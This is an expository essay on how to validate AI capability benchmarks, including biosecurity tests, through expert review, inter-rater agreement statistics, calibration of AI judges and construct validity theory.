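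### Do experts recognise questions that don't belong?

A developer can test how well a panel judges relevance by including some questions that the developer knows are irrelevant. Kreitchmann, Nájera and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Content Validity Assessment With Item Response Theory Modeling*, did this with a personality test. Eight psychologists with doctorates rated 120 statements for their relevance to conscientiousness. Psychologists had written 96 of them to measure that trait and 24 to measure others, such as extraversion.

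The content validity index explained 44% of the variance in whether a statement was one of the 96. It also explained 34% of the variance in how closely each of the 96 went with conscientiousness in the answers of 871 students. The ratings were therefore informative, but experts who approved a statement could easily be wrong about how well it would work.

Kreitchmann and colleagues extracted more information from the same ratings with a statistical model that estimates, and accounts for, how severe each expert is and how sharply each one separates relevant statements from irrelevant ones. The model's scores explained 57% of the variance in whether a statement was one of the 96, and 45% in how closely the 96 were related to the trait. The model can also handle experts who each rate only some of the items, which would be useful where specialists are scarce. But it needs a fairly large set of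 items with varied ratings, and it can estimate almost nothing if every expert rates every item very relevant.

Thirteen people without a psychology degree rated the statements too. On average they separated relevant from irrelevant statements less sharply than the experts did. Yet their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.90, against 0.92 for the eight experts. A large enough panel can therefore produce very consistent ratings without much expertise.

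Experts may also fail to foresee how an item will work once people answer it. In *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 13 experts rated every item, and each item got at least 11 votes, more than Ayre and Scally's table requires. The researchers then gave the questionnaire to 865 people and singled out three items for revision or removal. Two of these, on misconceptions about skin care, did little to distinguish people who knew more from people who knew less. The experts may have been right that the items were relevant, but relevance alone doesn't make an item informative.

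### Hidden distractors

Svihla and Gallup were developing a survey of "framing agency", a new concept in education that concerns how far students decide for themselves what a design problem is about. Hardly anyone outside their group was an expert on it, so they turned to specialists in neighbouring fields. They worried that these specialists would be reluctant to reject items, especially items close to their own research, and used irrelevant items to look for this bias.

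They wrote 52 items on framing agency and hid 17 others, called distractors, among them. Most of the distractors were about subjects that some of the experts had published on, such as motivation. Each expert received a one-page definition of framing agency and rated all 69 items from 1 ("not relevant") to 4 ("very relevant"), without knowing that some were distractors. Six of the ten experts invited returned the full survey.

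On average, the experts could tell the distractors from the real items, though the detailed results are less reassuring. They rated distractors from their own fields lower (2.1 on average) than the other distractors (2.6), so the feared bias toward their own fields did not appear.

| Subject of the distractors | Number of items | Average rating from specialists in that subject | Average rating from the other experts |
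|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| Identity and interest | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Self-directed learning | 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) | 3 | No specialists on the panel | 2.2 |
| Other | 3 | No specialists on the panel | 2.5 |

Svihla and Gallup treated an average of 2.5 or less as a reason to leave an item out. The three experts who had not published on self-directed learning gave the distractor items on that subject an average of 3.2, so a panel of only such experts would probably have included those items in the survey. The three who had published on the subject saw no connection between the items and framing agency. People seem better at recognising a misplaced item when they know what it measures.

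When a test crosses several specialities, a virologist may approve a question as a test of virology when a statistician would see that it mostly tests arithmetic. A panel that includes specialists in the skills the test is *not* supposed to measure may therefore catch more misplaced questions than a panel of virologists alone.

Six reviewers are too few to establish much, and Svihla and Gallup knew or had met all of them. They judged each reviewer's expertise only from publications, which leaves out teaching and industry work. They also had no comparison panel that rated the 52 real items without distractors. They point out that distractors could make the real items harder to judge or make reviewers more willing to reject items.

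Still, AI test builders could easily adopt the method. Suppose a developer has 60 draft questions for a test of tacit laboratory knowledge. It adds 20 that are accurate and well written but need no hands-on experience, like the one about the gel. Reviewers rate all 80 separately, without knowing which ones were added. If the panel approves five of those 20, its false approval rate is about 25%. The developer can use that rate to estimate how many misplaced drafts are likely to remain after review. If 12 of the 60 did not belong, the panel would approve about three of them.

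The estimate would be rough, because a panel that approved none of the 20 distractors could still have an underlying false approval rate of up to 14%. The result also depends on how good the distractors are. Any biologist would reject a question about car engines, so the developer needs near misses, preferably written by someone who isn't on the panel. The distractors also give the reviewers a third more work. But near misses for a biology test can be harmless, and the developer could publish the false approval rate without revealing any real questions.

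### The questions that nobody wrote

Relevance ratings can't show whether a test leaves out important topics, however many reviewers there are, because reviewers who rate questions one at a time have no occasion to mention missing ones. For example, experts could approve every question in a driving test that covers only parking signs, even though it has nothing on speed limits or right of way.

Spoto, Nucci and Vicovaro (2023) make this criticism in *Improving Content Validity Evaluation of Assessment Instruments Through Formal Content Validity Analysis*, saying that the usual methods do not precisely evaluate whether the items cover the whole construct. They propose a grid that records which parts of the construct each item touches, and a measure of how far experts agree on the entries. For a test of basic laboratory skill, the columns might be planning an experiment, preparing materials,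 noticing that something has gone wrong, and working out why. The gel question would get a mark in the last column, because it states what went wrong and asks only for the cause. If every question were like it, the column for noticing problems would be empty.

A gap shows up in the grid only if someone included the column for it. Experts therefore have to agree on what the construct consists of before they look at the items, and test developers seldom ask them to. Beck examined 72 reports on new psychological and educational tests, drawn from German research projects and two American journals between 2009 and 2015. Experts had helped with 56 of the tests. Developers had made 113 requests of them, of which 41 were about subject-matter qualities such as relevance and 33 were about wording. Only five were about whether the items represented the whole subject, and two were about how to define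 the subject. Beck used a convenience sample that contained no AI tests, but the imbalance is large.

Even when developers ask experts about coverage, the published score may not include the answers. Wang and colleagues asked their 13 experts to consider comprehensiveness as well as relevance, but calculated the index from the relevance ratings alone.

The same gap could exist in TroubleshootingBench, since scientists wrote its questions about procedures they had personally used. If none of them had used some important technique, the test would have no question on it, and reviewers could approve all 156 questions without noticing. A developer could check whether reviewers notice such gaps by using a variation on hidden distractors. The developer would remove every question on one skill, show new reviewers the remaining questions and a description of what the test should cover, and ask what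 was missing. If most of them didn't notice the gap, the developer would have little reason to trust them when they said the full test was complete.

### What to ask the experts

Beck also objects, more basically, that consensus does not guarantee correctness. Experts may be asked about matters of fact, such as whether the answer key is correct, or matters of opinion, such as whether an item is relevant. A vote cannot settle a question of fact, and nothing shows that the majority is right on a question of opinion.

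Averaging the ratings does not solve the problem. In one project Beck examined, 24 experts rated each item from 1 to 4 on how well it represented the subject. The developers dropped an item that averaged 2.4, but extensively revised and kept one that averaged 2.8. The same difference between 3.5 and 3.9 would have had no consequences. The average also hides the experts' reasons, and one well-reasoned objection may be worth more than several approvals given without much thought.

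Beck is less convincing on answer keys. He argues that one competent expert should be enough to confirm a fact, and that if several disagree, some of them are not real experts. This may be true of school mathematics, but GPQA's specialists missed about a third of the questions in their own fields, and a developer often cannot know in advance who is competent to answer a very specialised question.

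Relevance can also be less subjective than Beck suggests if the developer defines the construct well. A developer could ask reviewers whether a standard textbook or manual contains the answer, and which one, instead of asking whether the question is "relevant" to tacit knowledge. It could also ask whether they have encountered the problem in the lab and how they learned to solve it. Svihla and Gallup suggest adding a separate rating for items that relate to the construct, or even predict it, but do not measure it. Some of their experts had approved distractors because they thought confidence in settling disputes could help students work together, which may well be true but does not make confidence a measure of framing agency.

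Developers would also have to report what they asked the experts. Of the 56 projects in Beck's sample that used experts, ten did not clearly describe what the experts did, and only one fully reported how it chose them, what it asked and what they answered.

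## What does it show when graders agree?

Different graders might mark the same open-ended answer differently. Developers can check for this by having several people grade the same answers and calculating how well they agree. High agreement shows that a score depends little on who did the grading, but the graders can still all be wrong.

### When 90% agreement is barely better than chance

Suppose two specialists each read the same 100 answers from a model and flag those that would give dangerous help. Each flags seven, but they have only two in common.

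| | Second grader flags it | Second grader does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader flags it** | 2 | 5 |
| **First grader does not** | 5 | 88 |

The graders agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But if each had picked seven answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 87, because most answers would have gone unflagged by both (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.87). Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

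kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each grader had flagged half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

In a safety test, the rare dangerous answers are usually the ones that matter. The graders agreed on only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them flagged. Kappa is also imprecise with so few cases. Its margin of error here is roughly 0.45 either way, so a developer should publish the four counts along with kappa.

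Researchers often don't report how closely graders agreed. *Measurement Without Validity* surveys 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and finds that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders. Another five gave only a raw percentage, as high as 95.9% in one case. The survey deliberately included examples of different failures, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

### Choosing a measure

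Kappa is designed for two graders who put every answer into categories with no order. Rubric grading often involves more graders, missing grades or a scale of points. Krippendorff's alpha can handle all of these:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With alpha, the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 are nearly the same grade, while a 1 and a 5 are opposites. Ordinary kappa counts both pairs equally as disagreements. Alpha can use the squared difference, which makes the second pair count 16 times as much as the first. For the 100 answers above, which were graded in only two categories, alpha is 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

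The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical scores, such as marks out of 100. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between graders.

| Grading design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two graders, categories with no order | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more graders, categories with no order | Fleiss' kappa (a version for larger groups) or Krippendorff's alpha |
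| Ordered grades, such as 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha, or weighted kappa for two graders |
| Some grades missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation or Krippendorff's alpha |

There is no natural point at which agreement becomes good enough. Krippendorff suggested an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes 0.80 for any score that decides whether a developer can deploy a model, but says this is not an established standard.

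### Same ranking or same score?

The intraclass correlation has several forms, which can give very different results on the same data. The form for absolute agreement asks whether graders give the same scores:

*V*(answers) / [*V*(answers) + *V*(graders) + *V*(error)]

Here *V*(answers) is the variance due to real differences between answers, *V*(graders) is the variance due to some graders being stricter than others, and *V*(error) is the remaining variance. The form for consistency leaves out *V*(graders), so it isn't affected if one grader is always stricter.

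Suppose one grader gives four answers 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, and another gives them 10, 30, 50 and 70. The graders always differ by ten points, so their consistency is a perfect 1, while their absolute agreement is 0.93. If the first grader had instead given 40, 45, 50 and 55, and the second had given ten points less each time, consistency would still be 1 but absolute agreement would fall to 0.45. The gap between the graders is the same, but the scores vary less from answer to answer, so the gap makes up more of the total variation.

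The coefficient can even be negative when answers are very similar. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the overall quality of AI-written analyses of lung cancer data, and the coefficient for absolute agreement of a single rating was −0.15. The experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, which was more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI agent in the study.

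It also matters whether the coefficient describes one grader or the average of several. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* graders is

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

If a single grader has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three graders has a reliability of 0.75. The higher figure is misleading if only one person will grade each answer in the real test. Researchers usually mark the difference in brackets, writing ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement with a single grader and ICC(2,3) for absolute agreement with the average of three.

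### Three experts and an AI judge

FUSE, a test of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, shows how much a high coefficient can hide. GPT-4o-mini grades the test, so Jin and colleagues checked its scores against those of three specialists in chemical and biological safety. The specialists scored 50 conversations for "defence", how well a model holds out against five rounds of increasingly insistent requests. They also scored 50 answers for "harm", how usable the content would be to someone who wanted to misuse it. Both scales run from 0 to 100. The specialists worked independently and saw neither the model's name nor the AI judge's score.

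The experts agreed closely, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. This is the stricter form of the coefficient, which measures absolute agreement for a single grader. But one expert's defence scores averaged 51, while the others' averaged 62 and 63. The coefficient counts this gap as error, but scores varied so much between conversations that the gap lowered it only slightly. To reach 0.91 with averages that far apart, the conversations' underlying scores must have had a standard deviation of at least about 21 points.

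The low-scoring expert also gave lower harm scores, averaging 36 compared with 44 and 46 for the others. A low defence score means that a model is easy to manipulate, but a low harm score means that its answers are not very dangerous, so this expert doesn't seem to have been more worried about AI than the others. The way this expert used the scale may explain part of the difference. This person scored in steps of five and never gave full marks for any part of the harm score. When Jin and colleagues stretched this expert's harm scores to the full range, agreement rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

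Of the harm score's four parts, the experts agreed least on innovation, which measures how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. Two experts' scores averaged 4.1 and 4.4 out of 25, while the third's averaged 9.8. Jin and colleagues report an ICC(2,3) of 0.71, which is the reliability of all three experts' average. By the formula above, a single expert's reliability would be only about 0.45. This weakness matters because an answer adds much less danger if the same information is already public.

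The AI judge put the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But it scored them 23.8 points higher on average for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. Its absolute agreement with the experts' average was only 0.51 on both scales. The size of the gap also depended on how dangerous the experts thought the material was:

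| Experts' majority verdict | Judge's median excess, defence | Judge's median excess, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.5 points | 31.7 points |
| Borderline | 33.2 points | 25.5 points |
| Unsafe | 46.0 points | 2.3 points |

On defence, the judge's scores were close to the experts' when a model had behaved safely but far too high when it had not. Subtracting 24 points from every score would therefore make the scores for safe conversations too low and leave those for unsafe ones too high.

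Jin and colleagues conclude that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, can rank models but cannot measure absolute risk. Even its ranking of models by harm is doubtful. It scored answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other AI judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other companies' models. The 12 models' average harm scores were all within 8.6 points of each other, so a bias of that size could easily change their order. Newer models may be better graders, but a developer would have to check this for each new judge.

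### When experts disagree about what they are grading

Experts agreed much less on ImpactBench, a test of how AI models affect the people who use them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had panels of four or five experts judge whether models showed particular behaviours. For each behaviour, a panel rated the same nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail.

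| Behaviour | Pairs of experts giving the same rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests breaks or limits | 70% | 0.54 |
| Corrects false impressions of intimacy | 73% | 0.52 |
| Encourages real-world social connection | 70% | 0.50 |
| Helps a learner work through a problem in stages | 44% | 0.12 |

The comparison with FUSE is rough, because nine conversations are too few for precise figures and the alphas give the same weight to a split between "borderline" and "fail" as to one between "pass" and "fail". But the experts' comments suggest that much of the disagreement was about what the behaviours meant. Some distinguished between supporting a learner's own reasoning and giving step-by-step instructions. Others asked whether "real-world" connection included talking to people online. More careful experts wouldn't settle these questions, because the test's designers have to decide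 what the behaviours mean.

The same pattern appears in *Measurement Without Validity*, whose author classified the 55 papers and then had three AI models do so independently. The four raters agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha 0.83), which they could look up, but much less on whether the statistic was suitable (0.54), which required judgement. The paper also cites work by Jafari and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, with intraclass correlations of only 0.09 to 0.30. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that researchers who find such low agreement should conclude that they have not specified the construct well enough, rather than lower their standard.

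ImpactBench's AI judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.67. This looks better than the experts' agreement with each other, but a majority vote hides their disagreements. If three experts pass a conversation and two fail it, a judge that passes it counts as correct. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a score does not show whether the test measures what it is meant to measure.

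### How reliability limits validity

Unreliable grading limits how well a score can predict anything. Suppose that a grade *X* is the sum of *T*, the average grade that all suitable graders would give, and *E*, a random error that has nothing to do with the outcome of interest. Reliability is the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *T*. If *Y* is an outcome such as success in the laboratory, then

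correlation of *X* with *Y* = (correlation of *T* with *Y*) × √reliability.

The correlation between a grade and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the grade's reliability. A reliability of 0.85 limits the correlation to 0.92, and a reliability of 0.12 limits it to 0.35. A single expert's innovation score has an estimated reliability of 0.45, so its correlation with any outcome can be at most 0.67.

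Adding graders raises the limit. An average of five graders, each with a reliability of 0.45, has a reliability of about 0.80 and a limit of about 0.90. But adding graders doesn't change the correlation between *T* and *Y*, which could be zero. If graders reliably rewarded good handwriting, their scores could be almost perfectly consistent but unrelated to laboratory skill.

*BIABench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can analyse microscope images. A program scores each agent's final result by comparing it with the correct one. Separately, an AI judge uses a detailed rubric to score how well the agent carried out and reported its analysis. An expert cell biologist applied the same rubric to 20 attempts without seeing the judge's decisions. The biologist and the AI judge agreed on 87% of the rubric items that both could decide, with a kappa of 0.67.

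Yet the expert's scores for the 20 attempts had almost no correlation with the outcome scores (−0.03). The expert scored the methods of five attempts between 0.74 and 0.82, though their results were almost completely wrong, with outcome scores below 0.1 out of 1. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out a moderate correlation (the 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to 0.4), but the AI judge scored many more, and its scores also correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.29). The rubric was not meant to measure whether the result was right, and a clear, traceable analysis is valuable in itself. A developer would be mistaken only if it treated the rubric score as evidence that the agent could get the right answer.

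Agreement between graders also covers only one source of error. In 40% of the agent-task combinations that *BIABench* tested, the agent's outcome score varied by more than 0.2 between identical attempts. That variation would remain even if graders agreed perfectly, so a limit based only on their agreement is too optimistic.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

A rubric increases agreement by telling graders exactly what to reward. If the rubric rewards the wrong thing, they will agree on that too.

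In the earlier question about the gel, the student had reversed the electrical leads. A rubric might give one point each for mentioning the voltage, the salt solution, the thickness of the gel and the direction of the current. An answer that lists all four as possible causes would get full marks without diagnosing the problem, while one that says "the leads are reversed" would get only one point. Any two graders could agree perfectly when applying this rubric and still score the useless answer above the correct one.

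Simple criteria make grading more consistent. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which concerns AI health assistants, splitting broad principles into yes-or-no questions raised the intraclass correlation between an AI grader and six experts from 0.29 to 0.88. The paper calls its coefficient ICC3, which usually means the consistency form. That form would not reveal a grader that was always too generous. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), AI models and instructors grading physics exams agreed more on well-defined skills, such as converting between forms of a vector, than on skills that required the grader to interpret a long chain of reasoning.

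Requiring graders to agree can tempt a developer to keep whatever is easy to grade. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for testing AI in business, lets a measure count towards a decision only if kappa is at least 0.6, and otherwise requires a change to the rubric. That is sensible if graders disagree because the wording is vague, but the developer could also reach 0.6 by deleting the criterion that is hardest to grade, such as whether a plan would actually work. A checklist that gives one point per step would award 90% to a ten-step plan with one fatal mistake, even though that mistake can matter more than the nine correct steps.

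### Calibrating AI graders to a few experts

AI graders are attractive because experts are expensive and a developer may have thousands of answers to grade. For biosecurity agent tests, Liu and colleagues recommend fully automated checks where possible, then AI grading that researchers have validated, and human scoring only "in the worst case". They rank the methods by how many models and settings a developer can test with each, so the ranking does not mean that human grades are the least accurate.

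Often, very few experts validate an AI grader. Only one biologist did so for *BIABench*. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, one physician graded the severity of 20 findings that AI models had already graded. The physician and the models gave the same grade to 14 findings. The models had classed seven as critical, the most serious grade, and the physician gave four of those a lower grade. Weighted kappa was 0.63, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.86. The physician was also an author of the study and had written the rubric, so the result shows how well the models followed one person's standard. Another physician might have set a different threshold for "critical".

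Asking experts whether an AI grade is acceptable is an easier test than comparing it with their own grade. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts rated 96% of the AI grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the AI scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores. The study reports that this was close to the agreement among the human graders. Experts may therefore accept grades they would not have given.

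*EnterpriseVal* suggests a way to correct an AI judge that is systematically too generous or too strict. The judge scores every answer, and experts score a random sample of them:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert score − judge score) on the sample

If the judge's average is 80 and the experts score the sampled answers an average of 24 points lower than the judge did, the corrected average is 56. This correction works even if the judge's error varies from answer to answer, as it did in FUSE, because a random sample contains each kind of answer in roughly the right proportion.

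Correcting a judge's scores against expert grades requires a large enough sample. In FUSE, the differences between the judge's defence scores and the experts' had a standard deviation of about 26 points. With 50 expert-graded conversations, the margin of error on the correction would be about seven points either way. Those 50 came from a study of 12 models, so an even spread would give about four per model, far too few to correct each model's score separately. To reduce the margin to two points for each model, a developer would need about 660 expert-graded conversations per model. A developer with a better judge would need fewer, because the judge's errors would vary less.

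The correction also assumes that the experts are right. It moves the AI judge's average toward theirs, so it reproduces any mistakes they share. For human-graded chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only to reports that state how many graders there were and how the developer recruited them. The same facts about the human graders used to check an AI judge would help readers assess it, because their grades set its standard.

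### Letting a program check the result

A program that follows a fixed rule gives the same answer the same mark every time, so a second grader isn't necessary to show that it is consistent. But its rule can still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* gives the example of a program that marks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, and no measure of agreement would reveal the mistake.

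The paper also describes an airline booking test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. It cites another study, by Gurram, in which two human graders agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.84. A single AI judge agreed with the human graders with a kappa of 0.57. A program that searched answers for matching text had a kappa of 0.05 with them, hardly better than chance.

When a program compares results with real measurements, as in *BIABench*, a plausible explanation is much less likely to earn credit for a wrong result. But this requires knowing the correct result in advance, which developers cannot safely establish for the most dangerous biological tasks, and deciding how close an answer must be to pass. The program also doesn't check how the agent reached its result, so a lucky guess and a sound analysis can receive the same score.

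Developers can test a checking program much as they would test a human grader. They can give it answers they know are wrong, including an empty one, and see whether any pass. Specialists can then read a random sample of the real answers the program passed and another of those it failed. Separate samples are important when passes are rare, because a single random sample of 100 answers might contain only two or three passes.

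## Does expert approval of the content show that a test measures the capability?

Expert approval does not by itself show that a test measures the capability. A specialist can read a question and judge what it would demand of a person, but can't tell from reading it how a model will arrive at an answer, or whether the models that answer well would also be more help in a laboratory. Psychologists and educators had the same problem with school exams and hiring tests, and argued for decades about what else a tester has to show.

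### What counts as evidence

For some tests, a judgement about content is nearly enough to show that the test measures the capability. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the 500 words on a list can test them on a random sample of those words. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe establishing content validity by defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. This works only if everyone accepts that the universe defines what they want to measure. Nobody can list every way an experiment might fail, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting needs more support than a judgement about its content.

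Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to state a theory of the construct and use it to predict observable results. A theory of troubleshooting might predict that experienced scientists will outscore first-year students, that a term of bench work will raise scores more than a term of reading, and that high scorers will rescue more failed experiments. If such predictions keep failing, the tester has to give up the claim that the test measures troubleshooting. Cronbach and Meehl complained that many testers instead offered elaborate reasons why their tests ought to work, and wrote, "Rationalization is not construct validation." When a panel explains why a question should require hands-on experience, it is making a prediction that someone still has to check.

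They also suggested a rough calculation. If a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. A developer could do the same calculation for tacit laboratory knowledge. If models' scores on a tacit-knowledge test correlated 0.80 with their scores on a textbook biology test, the two tests would share 64% of their variance. That would be strong evidence against the tacit-knowledge test if the developer had defined tacit knowledge as independent of textbook knowledge, but weaker evidence if the developer expected one to help a model acquire the other.

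In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that the various kinds of validity are all parts of construct validity, and that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test. The same test can therefore support one conclusion but not another. Messick described two main ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may be too narrow, like a driving test that covers only parking signs, or the scores may partly depend on something else, as when a poor reader fails a history exam. Experts have traditionally judged whether tasks are relevant and representative, but Messick also wanted empirical evidence that people taking the test use the skills the tasks are meant to require.

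The current professional guidance in the United States is the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations of educators and psychologists publish jointly. It distinguishes five sources of evidence. The table applies them to a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

| Source of evidence | Question for a troubleshooting test | What experts can supply by reading the test |
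|---|---|---|
| Test content | Do the questions fit the skill and cover it? | Most of the evidence |
| Response processes | Do models answer by diagnosing the fault? | A guess, which transcripts or experiments have to check |
| Internal structure | Do the questions go together as the theory predicts? | A prediction, which needs answers from many models to check |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores go with laboratory success, and less with unrelated skills? | A prediction, which needs other measurements to check |
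| Consequences of testing | What happens when developers act on the scores? | Some foresight about likely effects |

A tester still has to combine this evidence. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed doing so with an explicit argument that lists and supports every step from the answers to the decision. More ambitious conclusions need more support. Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick pointed out another that Kane had left out. The test used a total score, which assumes that strength in one algebra skill can make up for weakness in another, and nobody had shown that this was appropriate. A total score on a biology test involves the same assumption. A model that excels at interpreting data and fails at planning can get the same total as a model with the opposite profile, though the two might give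 an attacker very different help.

Some theorists would not use the word "validity" for evidence about a test's content. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond keep the term "content validity" because practitioners and the public find it useful, and they think the argument is essentially about terminology. The psychologist Kevin Murphy started a more substantial dispute.

### Murphy's objection

Employers often justify a hiring test by showing that its content resembles the job. Murphy (2009), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, argued that this resemblance has little if any bearing on how well the test predicts performance. One reason is that scores on different selection tests usually correlate positively. Suppose a company hiring accounts clerks has to choose between an arithmetic test and a vocabulary test. Arithmetic is much closer to the job, but people who do well on one test tend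 to do well on the other, so the vocabulary test may predict who will be a good clerk almost as well.

The effect is stronger when an employer combines several tests. If the correlation between any two tests is *r*, the correlation between the average score on *k* tests and the average score on *k* entirely different tests is *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*], the same formula that gives the reliability of an average of *k* graders. With four tests in each set and *r* = 0.5, the correlation is 0.80. An employer who picked the four least relevant tests would still rank applicants in much the same order as one who picked the four most relevant.

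Murphy did think comparing a test with the job was useful, because it makes the test easier to defend in court, more acceptable to the people who take it, and more transparent in its development. Expert review of AI tests has similar benefits, since outsiders are more likely to trust a biology test if biologists have examined it.

Twelve commentaries followed. Tonowski (2009), in *"Content" Still Belongs With "Validity"*, accepted that a test's predictive value doesn't depend on how closely it matches the job, but objected that employers sometimes need a test for its specific content. For example, a hospital that needs someone who can read Portuguese can't replace a Portuguese test with a general reasoning test, however well reasoning predicts performance among people who already know the language. Tonowski also argued that content matters for construct validity because it helps establish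 what a score means.

In a rejoinder, *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?*, Murphy wrote that the commentaries contained very little evidence that the usual checks on content show whether people who do well on a test will do well in the job. Murphy suggested using content to form hypotheses about what a test will predict, then testing those hypotheses with other data.

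Murphy was asking whether a score predicts performance, while Tonowski was also asking what the score means. AI developers need to know both. A developer that predicted only that a model would be good at most things would not know whether to strengthen its biological safeguards, its cyber safeguards or neither.

### Do AI models' scores rise together too?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor, an underlying score calculated from the correlations between the benchmarks, accounted for 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two earlier studies in which the average correlations between benchmarks were 0.56 and 0.73. By the formula above, if the correlation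 is 0.73, average scores on two non-overlapping sets of four benchmarks would have a correlation of about 0.92.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one dominant factor, but it reports an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between a code-writing test and a test of difficult general knowledge. The analysis included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so this low figure may be a fluke.

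Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal. If the concepts are distinct, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. But except for summarisation, benchmarks for different capabilities correlated about as strongly as benchmarks for the same one.

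Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When Desai and colleagues sorted formats into just two groups, tests graded by an AI model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings. Their sample may not represent biology tests, and they did not remove the general factor before these comparisons. But the results held for both older and newer models.

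One of their examples shows how a specialist could approve an item that measures something else. In a question from a well-known test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. An expert on bias might reasonably approve this question because a biased model would choose John, but a model that reasons badly might choose John too. Models' accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with those on other tests of bias.

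Murphy's argument therefore seems to apply quite well to rankings of AI models. If a developer replaced half the questions in its biology test with questions about chemistry or law, the models might well finish in almost the same order. So a high rank on a biology test is weak evidence of a specifically biological capability, no matter who approved the questions.

His argument carries over less well to safety decisions, partly because the correlations come from very mixed groups of models. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size would be useless for comparing the vocabularies of adults. Correlations may likewise be much lower among the few strongest models, the ones that worry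 developers, than among all models.

A developer also usually needs to know whether a model can do something, rather than how it ranks against other models. Two tests can rank models identically even if every model passes the first and fails the second.

The most important difference is that employers have checked hiring tests for decades against how people later do their jobs, while AI developers lack data on real performance and have only a few laboratory trials. Murphy could dismiss evidence about content because better evidence was available, but an AI developer who did the same might have little evidence left.

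Developers can also change a model in ways that break the usual correlations. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared small language models trained with and without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Removing the documents reduced the average score on tests of that biology from 40% to 30%, but the average on four general tests barely changed (from 56.1% to 55.5%). A prediction of the filtered model's knowledge of dangerous biology based on its general ability would therefore have been too high. This is the situation Tonowski had in mind, in which only a test with the right content works.

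### How a model can answer without the skill

Experts judge what a question requires by imagining how a person would answer it, so their judgment may not hold for models. A model may have read the answer in its training text, ruled out the other options, or picked up on a pattern in the wording. Messick calls this "construct-irrelevant easiness", which occurs when extraneous clues or familiar material let someone answer without the skill being tested. One of his examples is a reading test that uses a passage some readers already know well. A language model has read so much that almost any published material could be familiar to it.

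Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers. In one case they cite, a researcher did this with a Navy aptitude test and found that people used both mathematical reasoning and spatial visualization to answer it. OpenAI did something similar when it read its models' transcripts and found the "single_true" label. Reading transcripts is less conclusive, though, because a model's written reasoning can leave out whatever produced the answer.

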